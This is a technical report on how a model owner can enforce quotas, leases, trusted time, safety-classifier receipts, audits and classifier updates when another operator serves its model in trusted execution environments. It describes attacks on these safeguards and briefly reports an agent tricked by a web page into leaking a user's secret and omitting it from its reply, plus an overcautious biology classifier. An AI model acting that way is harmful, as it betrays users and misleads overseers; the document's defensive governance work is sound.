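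Before sending the real key, the owner should test the policy with a key that protects nothing. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* provides a good starting list of tests. The site must refuse the key to an unapproved workload image, guest image or runtime policy, to a pod with altered launch settings, and to a GPU in the wrong mode. It should also record which measurement caused each refusal.

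Launch C could pass every test on that list, because the operator changed only the contents of an attached file. The owner therefore also needs to test each setting that affects the classifier. Its engineers can change one value, restart the stack and check whether the stack still receives the test key. If it does, they must either show that the change cannot weaken the filter, as with the operator's stricter threshold, or correct the policy before the real weights arrive.

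## Enforce rate limits, quotas, expiry dates and customer lists

A classifier can assess a request from its text alone, but enforcing a quota also requires a record of earlier requests. If the national cloud's licence allows each approved customer 10,000 requests a day until 31 December, the serving stack needs a count of the customer's requests, the current date and the customer's identity. Attestation can prove that the stack contains the code for these checks. But the operator supplies the machine's clock and the disk that holds the count, and often supplies the customer accounts too, so approved code can still give the wrong answer.

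### How an operator can reset a counter

A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so a restarted copy has to reload its count from storage that the operator controls. The stack can encrypt and sign the saved count to prevent anyone from changing it, but an old count still has a valid signature. In a rollback attack, the operator restarts the stack and gives it this morning's file instead of the latest one. (Rollback can also bring back an old classifier.)

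*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, illustrates this with the messaging app Signal, which lets users recover a backup with a short PIN and limits the number of wrong guesses. A dishonest cloud provider could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the earlier count and guess again.

In a cloning attack, which needs no old file, the operator starts several copies of the same program, and each counts only the requests it receives. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications built on SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs, and found 14 that were vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 already used a counter that prevented rollback. The processor derives the storage key from the program's identity and the machine, so SGX clones on one machine share a key and can also read each other's saved secrets.

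The national cloud would probably use confidential virtual machines, so these figures may not apply to it directly. The key-release sequence also gives it some protection, because each copy creates its own key pair and a clone cannot open a key sealed to another copy. The owner would weaken that protection by letting the stack save the model's key to disk for faster restarts. It is safer to keep the key only in memory and make every restarted copy return to the broker for it.

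Even an honest operator can exceed the quota, because the national cloud is supposed to run 20 copies. If each one counts separately, a customer can send

20 × 10,000 = 200,000 requests a day.

If the counts exist only in memory, restarting all 20 copies at noon raises this to 400,000. With enough restarts, only the capacity of the machines limits use. Restarts weaken a per-minute limit less, because loading a large model often takes longer than a minute, but 20 separate counters still multiply the limit by 20.

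### Where to keep the count

The simplest remedy is to give each copy a fixed share of 500 requests per customer. This adds no delay, but a customer whose requests reach only three of the copies gets refused after 1,500. Restarts can still reset the counts. If the copies restart every hour and lose their counts, the customer can send 240,000 requests a day (500 × 20 × 24), which is more than with the original mistake. A twenty-first copy would add another 500 unless the broker numbered the shares and gave each number to only one running copy.

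A shared counter in one TEE applies the limit across all 20 copies but adds a short network trip. If the counter fails, the whole service stops. The operator could also roll it back or run two counters. The model owner could prevent such tampering by running the counter itself, but every request would then depend on a connection abroad, and the owner would learn how much each account uses the model.

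Copies can reduce this traffic by reserving requests in blocks. For example, when a copy reserves 100 requests, the counter deducts all 100 before the copy serves any. A crash can waste part of the block but never gives the customer extra requests. The blocks should shrink as the customer approaches the limit, because otherwise 20 copies could hold up to 2,000 unused requests while other copies refuse the customer's requests.

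#### Hardware counters

Some machines have a monotonic counter, which can go up but not down. The stack increases this counter and saves the new value in the same file as the usage count. After a restart, the stack rejects any file whose saved value is lower than the counter's.

Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *ROTE*, found that SGX's counters took 80 to 250 milliseconds to increment and wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A copy that serves 100,000 requests a day and writes once per request would wear out a counter in less than 11 days, although writing once per 100 requests would extend this to almost three years. An operator could also delete the counters by reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing a battery from the machine. A counter on one machine would not count requests to the other 19, and Briongos and colleagues report that SGX hardware counters are unavailable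 in the cloud.

#### Counters replicated among TEEs

ROTE, the system that Matetic and colleagues built, has the machines remember one another's counters:

1. A TEE that wants to update its state sends its new counter value to TEEs on other machines.
2. It waits until enough of them confirm the value, then saves its state and continues.
3. After a restart, it asks the others for its latest value and rejects any saved state that is older.

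The group needs n = f + 2u + 1 machines to tolerate f compromised ones and u unreachable ones. The national cloud's 20 machines could tolerate 5 compromised and 7 unreachable. An update takes only 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network. The operator could still roll back the count, but only by resetting the whole group to its initial state. That would be hard if several companies owned the machines, but here one operator can switch off all 20. The security agency should therefore hold some of the machines and approve any new group.

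Nimble uses ordinary storage for its ledger, a list that programs can add to but not rewrite. Small programs called endorsers run inside TEEs, store the latest entry and have no command for reverting to an earlier one. To read the count, the stack sends the endorsers a random number, and a majority of them must sign the latest entry together with that number.

Suppose each customer has a ledger, each request adds one entry, and the stack has to specify the position of each entry it adds. If a customer's quota is 10,000 requests and two copies of the stack try to record the 10,000th at once, only one gets that position. The other has to read the ledger again and refuse its request because the quota has been reached.

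Angel and colleagues measured delays below 3.2 milliseconds for 90% of operations when Nimble kept its ledger in memory. With Microsoft's Azure Table storage, a typical write took 30 to 40 milliseconds, and a few took as long as two seconds. The Azure version still handled about 2,600 writes a second, more than 100 times what the national cloud needs. Batching writes can leave a short period in which rollback goes unnoticed, but reserving blocks of quota in advance avoids this because the system deducts each block before it is used.

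Unlike ROTE, Nimble lets an operator replace failed machines. If a majority of endorsers lose their memory at once, Nimble stops giving valid answers instead of accepting an old count. The parties can then restart from a saved copy of the ledger, but an old copy would give customers back requests they had already used, so the owner and the agency should both approve the restoration. *Confidential Federated Computations* describes a similar group of TEEs that protects a "privacy budget", a running total that limits how much analysts may learn from people's data, so the technique can protect more than simple counters.

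| Remedy | Added delay | What happens in a failure | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 500 per copy | None | Customers lose the stopped copy's share | That the operator will not restart or add copies to gain requests |
| One shared counter | One network trip | The service stops once reserved blocks run out | Whoever can restart or duplicate the counter |
| SGX hardware counter | 80–250 ms per write | That machine's count is lost | The hardware, and whoever can open the case |
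| ROTE | 1–2 ms on a local network | Works while enough machines respond | That nobody resets the whole group |
| Nimble | About 3 ms in memory, or 30–40 ms for writes to cloud storage | Works while a majority of endorsers respond | The endorsers' TEEs, and whoever approves recovery |

For the national cloud, a replicated counter with reserved blocks is the best choice. But Angel and colleagues don't cover physical attacks on TEEs, and the operator's staff can touch the machines. If enough of the replicas were in rooms that only the agency can enter, the operator would at least need the agency's help to tamper with the counter.

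### Leases, from renewal to shutdown

The broker can't limit the number of running copies unless it can detect when one has stopped. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) explains why a simple register of running copies fails. Suppose copy 7 stops responding and a replacement tries to take its place. The register has no way to distinguish a crash from the operator blocking copy 7's messages. If it accepts the replacement, both copies may run, but if it always refuses, it can never replace a crashed copy.

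A lease solves this by fixing a time after which the old copy must have stopped. In the national cloud, it could work as follows:

1. **Grant.** When the broker releases the model's key, it also signs a lease for copy 7. The lease names the copy's public key and lasts 30 minutes.
2. **Renewal.** After 10 minutes, the copy sends new attestation evidence. The broker checks that the release policy still permits the software and that nobody has suspended the licence, then signs another 30-minute lease.
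3. **Missed renewal.** If the broker doesn't answer, the copy keeps serving and trying again until its current lease ends.
4. **Lapse.** The copy refuses new requests and stops releasing tokens from unfinished answers.
5. **Wiping.** It erases the key and the decrypted weights from the memory of the CPU and GPUs. To start again, it has to repeat the full key release.

The Weight Custody Manifest also specifies renewable authorisation, but the Agentic AI Foundation article warns that a recorded state of "lapsed" does not prove that the program wiped the memory. The owner therefore has to test the wiping on the real hardware, especially the GPUs, which hold most of the weights.

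The stack also has to check the lease at the right moment, because an operator could pause a copy just after it checked a valid lease and resume it after the lease had ended. Fernandez and colleagues reduce this risk by checking the lease every second and whenever the program makes a system call that could send information outside the program. In a licensed stack, the natural place for the check is the step that releases tokens, which already waits for the classifier.

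A shorter lease lets the owner suspend the service faster but makes it more vulnerable to broker faults. With a five-minute lease, the national cloud could answer at most about 7,000 requests after a suspension, instead of 42,000, but a broker fault lasting a few minutes could stop all 20 copies. The operator can reduce this risk with a second broker, as long as both brokers use the same replicated record and cannot assign copy 7's place twice.

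### Getting the time from an operator's machine

Leases and expiry dates depend on a clock, which an operator can set back to make an expired licence look valid or set forward to get the next day's quota early.

Confidential virtual machines already protect one useful clock, the processor's timestamp counter, which rises at a steady rate. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Intel's TDX detects attempts by the host to shift this counter, and how AMD's SecureTSC keeps it rising steadily whatever the host does. But in SGX, the operating system can interrupt the program and change the counter before resuming it.

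A steady counter is enough for a lease, provided the stack starts counting from the right moment. *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) requires the holder's lease to fall entirely within the period recorded by whoever granted it. The stack can meet this requirement by recording its counter reading, t₀, before it sends a renewal request, and stopping at t₀ + L, where L is the length of the lease. The broker starts its own period later, when it receives the request, so an operator who delays the request or the reply only shortens the time that the copy can run.

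The counter measures elapsed time but doesn't give the date. For that, the stack needs a signed answer from a time server. Encryption and signatures cannot stop the operator from delaying that answer, a limitation that *SoK* (2025), a survey of trustworthy clocks, also notes. The usual internet method compares four times to estimate how far the machine's clock is behind the server's:

θ = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

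The machine sends a request at T₁, the server receives it at T₂ and replies at T₃, and the machine receives the reply at T₄. If the operator holds the reply for ten minutes, T₄ rises by ten minutes and the formula sets the clock five minutes slow. The stack can limit this error to at most half a second by rejecting any reply that takes more than one second to arrive.

A trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip found in many servers, is a weaker alternative. Trach and colleagues report that a signed TPM reading takes 50 to 600 milliseconds, and the operating system can delay that reading too. Bettinger and colleagues note that an attacker can misconfigure a TPM so that its clock runs up to 32.5% fast or slow. With the slowest clock, a 30-day licence would last about 44 days.

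Several machines can also check one another's clocks. In Triad, an earlier system, machines adopted the fastest clock in the group, so one manipulated machine could push the others' clocks far into the future. In a national cloud, that would give every customer new daily quotas. TriHaRd lets machines compare clocks without copying them, and stops a machine from giving out the time if its clock disagrees with too many others. It works if fewer than half the machines have a compromised operating system, so it would not protect an owner from an operator who controlled them all.

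### What an offline site can use instead

In the offline version of the national cloud, the security agency runs the key broker, so the agency can renew leases over the local network. It can also run a time server in its own locked room. The owner then has to trust the agency about the date and about any decision to stop renewing leases.

For more control, the owner can issue a signed licence with a request budget as well as an expiry date, and send it by courier on a physical drive. A one-week licence might allow 14 million requests, after which the stack stops even if someone has frozen the clock. The replicated counter has to record the licence's serial number and deduct each block of requests, or the operator could reuse the budget by loading the same drive again.

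A reset of the whole group could still erase that record. To prevent reuse of an old licence, the stack can generate a random challenge each time the group starts, and the owner can include it in the licence it signs. An old licence then won't match the new challenge. The site would have to send out a small amount of data, which a government may dislike. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises the same concern about air-gapped data centres, because its chip design would need to export about 10 kB. A single 32-byte challenge for the group would be short enough for an official to inspect and type by hand.

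The owner cannot withdraw an offline licence early. A shorter licence limits what the site can do after the owner changes its mind, but the courier has to come more often, and hospitals may lose the service if the courier is late. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a softer rule for chips, under which a chip can still perform a basic set of safe actions without a current licence. The national cloud could similarly keep serving hospitals at a low rate for a few days, provided the owner agreed to this when it approved the stack.

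### Earlier proposals for metering chips and models

Offline licensing began as an idea for controlling AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes giving a chip a fixed budget of calculations and requiring outside permission to continue once that runs out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that firmware updates might make this possible on current chips. A regulator could sign a licence for a particular chip, with a limit set in calculations or clock time, and deliver the licence on a drive.

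*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100 already counts calculations and memory use but would need additional logic to enforce a licensed maximum. A newer proposal would add small security blocks to the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, that deduct from an allowance as the chip works. These counters would suit a limit on total computing, but a chip cannot detect whether a calculation serves a hospital or an excluded company, so the serving stack must still enforce each customer's quota.

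Later work is closer to what a running service needs. *Resourced Authority* (2026) separates a slow online process, which signs a budget and an expiry date, from a fast local one that counts each use. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises controls that can only switch a chip on or off and argues for adjustable limits. A serving stack can apply such limits without new chips by slowing a customer's requests before cutting off access.

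*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) proposed metering a model by running it inside a TEE on the customer's machine, so that the provider could still charge for each query. At the time, SGX gave an application only about 90 MB of protected memory. Its saved state was also vulnerable to rollback, which the paper left to separate counters or distributed systems. GPUs with confidential modes have since removed the memory constraint for large models, and Nimble is one answer to rollback.

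*Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter form of metering. The user sends the owner a hash or other features of each input and receives a permission token that works only for that input. Without a valid token, the model should give useless answers, even to someone who can inspect all its parameters. If the owner issued every token itself, the national cloud would need 2 million approvals a day and could not work offline. With leases and reserved blocks, the owner gives up this control over individual requests so that the service can keep running when the connection breaks.

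### Customer and country restrictions

A quota of 10,000 requests per customer is ineffective if one customer can open ten accounts and make 100,000. The stack must therefore identify the organisation behind each account, but an operator that runs the login system could register any number of fake hospitals.

A signed credential makes this harder. Someone other than the operator checks the organisation and signs a file containing its identifier, sector, country, quota, expiry date and public key. The hospital's software signs each request with the matching private key, and the stack checks both signatures inside the TEE. It then deducts the request from the hospital's quota, whichever account sent it. Each request signature should cover a number that the hospital uses only once, or the operator could resend old requests and use up the hospital's quota.

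| Restriction | Credential the stack could check | Who could vouch for it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved customers only | Certificate for the organisation | The model owner, or an agency it accepts | The customer shares its key or forwards answers |
| Hospitals only | Signed statement of sector | The health ministry or a medical regulator | A hospital uses the model for other work |
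| Organisations in one country only | Signed statement of legal registration | The company registry | Staff or partners connect from abroad |
| Named users only | Staff credential linked to the organisation's certificate | The customer's own login system | Colleagues share a login |

The owner can certify customers itself if there are only a few hundred, but a government may not want a foreign company to hold a list of the ministries and hospitals that use the service. The agency could instead sign certificates that identify customers by number rather than name. The owner would then have to trust the agency not to give one ministry several numbers, though an independent auditor could check the list.

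Checking customers' identities is also harder for a service than for a few large computing contracts. Ansari points out that identity checks on buyers of training compute usually cover large, identifiable customers with long jobs, whereas software may send a running model huge numbers of small requests. A reseller makes the problem worse, because one certificate can hide thousands of users. The licence could require a separate certificate for each of the reseller's business customers, or give the reseller one quota to divide among them.

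The stack also needs an up-to-date record of which customers have lost their approval. If it reads a list of revoked certificates from the operator's disk, the operator can supply last month's list. To prevent this, the broker can put the current list's hash in each renewed lease, and the stack can reject all requests if the list on disk doesn't match that hash. At an offline site, the list is only as recent as the last delivery, unless the agency has authority to add names itself.

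Country restrictions are the hardest of these rules to apply because they can refer to the location of the company, the user or the server. A certificate can show where a company is registered. A user can easily disguise their internet address, and the operator's gateway, which reports the address to the stack, could also report a false one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reviews chips that could work out their location from radio signals, but those would locate the server, not the user.

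## Produce evidence that the safeguards ran

Suppose a hospital gets a dangerous answer from the national cloud in June, and in September a regulator asks whether the classifier examined it. The key broker's records show that this copy of the model had loaded the approved classifier when it started, perhaps weeks before the answer, but they contain nothing about the answer.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes the missing kind of evidence, a proof of execution, which shows that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. The regulator needs this proof for the classifier. A receipt, which is a signed record that a given program handled a given request and response, can provide it.

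### What a receipt contains

A receipt can identify an exchange without containing its text. In the national cloud, the classifier stage could make one like this:

1. The hospital's software includes a secret random number, s, in its encrypted request.
2. The classifier stage checks the request, and then checks the answer as the model writes it.
3. After the last check, the stage computes c = H(s ‖ H(request) ‖ H(response)).
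4. It signs c together with its own measurement, the hash of the classifier's settings, the verdict, the time and a serial number.

The hospital keeps the text, s and the receipt. If the regulator asks, the hospital hands over all three, and the regulator recomputes c. The model owner doesn't have the text, so it can check the signature, measurement and serial number but cannot tell what the exchange was about. If c were computed without s, anyone with the receipt could hash likely questions and answers until one pair matched.

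The receipt is good evidence only because the measured program issues it after the check has finished. The hash does not force the classifier to run, so someone has to read the code to confirm that the program works this way.

Streaming complicates this, because the stack cannot hash the whole answer until the model finishes writing it. A user who disconnects halfway would have some text and no receipt. The signed record in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) includes the answer's length and whether it is complete, so a stack could also sign for a partial answer. *AEX* (2026) adds receipts for software that changes a request or an answer on the way. For example, the national cloud would need these receipts if its gateway translated answers, because the translated text would no longer match c.

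### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues' wrapper also issues receipts. They had in mind a developer who advertises a safety check and then skips it. An operator who finds the owner's classifier inconvenient has a similar motive to skip it.

The measured wrapper is a complete system image for AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. When it starts, it isolates the network and launches a small server, and the agent inside can reach a language model only through that server. The server runs the safety check on everything that passes through it, including tool calls, and forwards permitted requests to the model. For each reply r to an input x, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement and Hash(x, r). A user can build the public wrapper, check that its measurement matches the signed one, and recompute the hash from the input and reply.

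Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks:

| Attack | How the user's check failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Change a line of the safety check | The measurement did not match | 10 of 10 |
| Change a random byte of the attestation | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| Change the reply after signing | The hash did not match | 100 of 100 |

Any correct use of hashes and signatures should catch all of these, so the trials test the programming more than the design. None of them included an attempt to break into the TEE or get the agent to bypass the check.

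With one set of prompts, the 25% to 38% slowdown from the TEE added less than a second per step. Generating a reply took an average of 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05, and the safety check took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and the user could verify one in 5 milliseconds. The TEE machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent, mainly because the TEE has to hold the whole system in memory. This multiple would not apply to the national cloud, which needs large GPU servers with or without receipts.

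The attestation covered only the code that called outside services for the agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard. A receipt would therefore look the same if the outside company had replaced Llama Guard with a weaker model. A licensed stack can avoid this by keeping the classifier's weights inside the measured boundary. Even then, a receipt is still valid when the classifier's verdict is wrong, and Llama Guard missed nearly half of the unsafe examples in these tests.

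The public demonstration, a chatbot on Telegram, also left the user's question out of the hash. If the national cloud did the same and a pharmacist received the answer "Yes, they are safe to take together," the receipt would be valid whichever two drugs the pharmacist had asked about.

If each attestation takes 100 milliseconds, attesting to 100,000 requests a day would take each copy in the national cloud about 2.8 hours. It would be faster to attest once and sign receipts with a key that never leaves the TEE. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* takes this approach, and also prevents a user's software from confirming one request twice. But an attacker who took over the stack after the attestation could keep signing with that key. The stack could create a new key each time it attests to renew its lease, which would at least tie every receipt to evidence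 no more than half an hour old.

### Attestable Audits

A customer may also want to know how well the approved software performs. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to prove a test result for a model that nobody outside the company can inspect:

1. The auditor and the model provider each check the attestation of a newly started TEE. The auditor then sends it encrypted test questions and scoring code, and the provider sends it encrypted weights.
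2. The TEE runs the test and produces one overall result.
3. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The TEE publishes this statement in a public log.
4. When the provider later serves the model, another TEE confirms that its weights have the same hash. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the response, the model and the test result.

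The provider never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the prompts in a toxicity test. The work was slow and expensive because Nitro Enclaves have no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

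Proof-of-guardrail is evidence that a check ran on one answer, but not of how good the check is. An attestable audit provides evidence of a model's score on a set of questions, without showing that any classifier examined a later answer. The national cloud could combine them by having the auditor test the classifier with its settings. A receipt with the same hashes as the audit would then link an answer to a classifier with a known score. *PAL*M* offers a way to make such attestations on a CPU and GPU together, including for chat sessions.

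The owner has to serve the exact version that the auditor tested. Schnabl and colleagues describe a method that lets a provider compress a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), audit the compressed copy and publish proof that it came from the full model. The two may still behave differently.

### Missing receipts

Even if every receipt is valid, some exchanges may have no receipt. Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash-chained log that the agent's own software kept about itself revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

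An operator can also delete the latest entries from a chain, and the rest will still be valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, acknowledges that its own log has this weakness. The remedy is for someone other than the operator to hold the latest hash and the number of entries.

Serial numbers also reveal missing receipts. If copy 7 of the model issued 100,000 receipts on Tuesday and the auditor receives 99,950, 50 are missing. The stack should take the total from the replicated counter that already protects quotas from rollback. The inference program should separately count the requests it serves. If that count is higher than the classifier stage's, some requests reached the model without passing through the classifier.

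*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a customer can check that a log is complete. The log service signs n, the number of the customer's latest entry, together with a fresh challenge from the customer. The customer then confirms that entries 1 to n are all there. To prevent a dishonest company from writing to one log and showing customers another, each log has its own key, and the inference service has to tell customers the key of the log it writes to.

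### Public and secret classifiers

Anyone can check a public classifier. A hospital could rebuild it, compare its measurement with the one in a receipt, and test it on its own examples. But an attacker could also download it and try millions of disguised requests on their own hardware, without quotas or alerts, before sending the national cloud one that works. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their system, which requires the safety check to be open source.

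If the owner keeps the classifier's weights secret, an attacker has to experiment through the service, where each attempt uses up quota and may trigger an alert. But this only slows the attacker, since every block or answer still reveals something about the classifier. Secrecy also gives the government a reason to be suspicious, because a foreign company could have trained the classifier to block criticism of that company's own government, and nobody could find this by reading the code.

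The owner can keep less secret by publishing the program and the list of categories while encrypting the classifier's weights, as it does the model's. The security agency can then test the classifier with its own questions inside a TEE and publish the score, as in an attestable audit. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) offers a purely cryptographic alternative for language models. The company commits to its secret weights once and later proves that those weights produced a response. Each proof reveals the rest of the configuration, so an owner who adapted the method for a classifier would have to reveal the classifier's settings.

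For the national cloud, publishing everything except the weights seems the best choice. The agency's tests would probably miss a carefully hidden bias, but they would catch a crude one, and the attacker would still have to work through the service.

### Evidence that does not expose prompts

The simplest way to supervise use is to keep every prompt and answer and let the model's owner read them. One example is Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares with a newer OpenAI system. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* discusses, also affect retention, so a buyer should check the current terms. A ministry that moved its work to a national data centre to keep it from foreigners is unlikely to agree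 to such a requirement.

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that preventing misuse may not require collecting chats. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and gives the author's own views. The proposal is to build filters, access checks and logging into the software that every request has to pass through. A second private system would judge whatever the filters flagged. Auditors would inspect the software and its attestation instead of people's conversations. Gloria Z expects companies to build much of this anyway, because customers will pay for private AI.

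This is a good fit for a licensed stack, which already has a measured classifier. Its main cost is that an owner who never sees a prompt has trouble discovering what the filters miss. Three kinds of evidence give the owner some of that information back:

| Evidence | What the owner receives | What it can uncover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Daily totals | A classifier that has stopped blocking, or a sudden rise in flagged requests | Totals cannot show whether a particular block was right |
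| Sealed logs | Nothing, until the keyholders agree to open an entry | What happened in a disputed exchange | Whoever gets the keys can read the prompts |
| Escalation of single cases | An alert, or one exchange | Serious misuse while it is happening | It covers only what the classifier flagged |

If the national cloud normally blocks 2,000 requests a day and the total falls to 3, the owner can tell that something is wrong without reading any requests. But small totals can expose people. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, a count of one question about it identifies the hospital. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that computes totals inside TEEs and protects them with methods such as differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. Noise of about ten would hide a single question but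 barely change a total of 2,000. Outsiders can detect whether the company running the system is looking at more detailed data, even if the company refuses to cooperate.

**Sealed logs.** The stack can encrypt each exchange and store it beside its receipt. *EigenAI* (2026) does this with a single key for the whole application, so whoever holds that key can read every exchange. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lets the keyholder reveal one event and keep the others secret, which is useful in a dispute over a single answer. In the national cloud, the owner and the agency could each hold half of every entry's key, so that neither could open an entry alone. A government could still order the agency to hand over its half and press the owner for the other. Deleting old entries promptly would limit how much the government could read, since a 30-day log would contain 60 million exchanges.

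A sealed log also permits spot checks that no person has to read. Gloria Z suggests that auditors could rerun randomly chosen work inside confidential machines. An approved TEE could open 500 random exchanges, run the classifier again and compare the new scores with the recorded ones. If a fault had made the stack skip the classifier and record made-up scores for 1% of exchanges, the chance of catching at least one would be

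1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The owner would receive only the number of mismatches.

**Escalation.** OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related interactions. The customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it under the customer's keys. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content, for example to appeal. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for human review. OpenAI also says, in a separate statement about privacy, that threats to life and other critical risks may go to human reviewers. The national cloud's licence would likewise have to list the cases in which a person may read a conversation.

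Shiina and colleagues point out that repeated alerts can add up to a leak. An alert that reports one of eight categories and one of four severities has 32 possible values, so it carries at most 5 bits. A malicious program that controlled the alerts could send out 5,000 bits in 1,000 alerts, enough for a few sentences of a prompt.

Their own system, CORDE, makes every such disclosure visible to the customer. Before anything derived from a user's data leaves the TEE, the software must record the exact contents, recipient and reason in a log that the user can read. In a demonstration with made-up data, a web page tricked an AI agent into sending out a user's secret while it looked up a café's opening hours. The agent's reply didn't mention the leak, but the user found it in the log and reported it without revealing the secret. A second agent then read the conversation inside the TEE and sent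 the company an explanation that left the secret out.

Each record took 43 milliseconds on average, which lengthened the agents' tasks by 0.44%. The log could accept about 877 records a second, so the national cloud, at 23 requests a second, could record an alert for every request. But CORDE does not prevent a leak, and it relies on customers to read their logs and on the company to care about being caught.

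Some cases need a person because a classifier can't settle whether a request was really prohibited. Ideally, the operator could prove to the owner that an expert had judged a request harmless, without revealing the request. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can do this for every check that depends on outside judgement. It becomes possible if the expert signs each judgement. The national cloud could therefore have a chemist approved by both sides read a flagged exchange and sign a verdict. The owner would learn the verdict but not the request, and would have to trust the chemist.

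### Trust in the chip makers

All of this evidence except the purely cryptographic proofs depends on the hardware. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with TEEs is that this hardware is hard to audit. Outsiders can rebuild open-source software, but they cannot take apart a finished chip to confirm that it matches its design. The chip makers also create or certify the keys that sign attestations. Anyone who misused that power could produce a valid attestation for any measurement without owning a chip, and then forge receipts for answers that no classifier had checked.

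An operator that only wants to avoid a strict filter is unlikely to have a chip maker's help. A state might get that help through pressure or theft, and the national cloud's government might fear the same of the country that makes its chips. Gloria Z hopes that open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra will eventually make the hardware easier to check, though the factories will remain hard to inspect.

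Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the work on TEEs from different makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. The national cloud could repeat its 500 spot checks on a second maker's machines. A forger would then need both makers' keys, but the prompts in the sample would be exposed if either maker's TEE failed.

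## Keep the classifier current after the weights are delivered

A valid receipt can show that an approved classifier checked an answer, even if attackers learned to get past that classifier months ago. A company that hosts its own model can replace an outdated classifier at any time. In the national cloud, the model owner also has to deliver the replacement to another operator's data center, have it accepted there, and prevent anyone from restoring the old one.

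### Why a classifier goes out of date

Attackers keep finding new ways to disguise prohibited requests. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that leading classifiers can stop as few as 12% of attacks of a type that was not in their training data. The adaptive classifier in that study learned to stop all of them after a median of two updates, so this weakness can often be fixed once someone notices it.

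Harmful requests on a new subject can be harder to detect than familiar ones disguised in a new way. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates its commercial classifier. When customers' traffic began to include requests for help with gambling, which the classifier had not been trained to recognise, it caught only 43% of the harmful ones. Ming and colleagues also tried AdaptiveGuard's method, which looks for unusual inputs, but it never triggered on two of their three new subjects because those requests used ordinary language.

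Owners also revise what their classifiers block. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, retraining it and checking the result. The August version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. A hospital still using the June classifier would have kept losing help with ordinary tasks such as interpreting lab results. If it had licensed only Fable 5, its blocked requests would have gone unanswered, whereas Anthropic's own customers got answers from the weaker model.

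The owner may also replace the model, and a probe made for the old weights may not work on the new ones. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

### How quickly companies respond

Sangfor has published the most detailed timings. It faced 15 new threats between April and June 2026, and its automated system produced working updates for 14 of them in two months. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Staff working by hand had needed 40 to 90 hours per update and could handle only three or four threats a month. These times exclude the review before release, which Ming and colleagues say now partly determines how quickly updates are released.

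The system failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, and handed it to human staff. A country that wants its own data centre partly to serve such a language might wait longest for fixes. Sangfor's classifier is also small and handles only single exchanges, so fixes may be slower when misuse develops over a long conversation.

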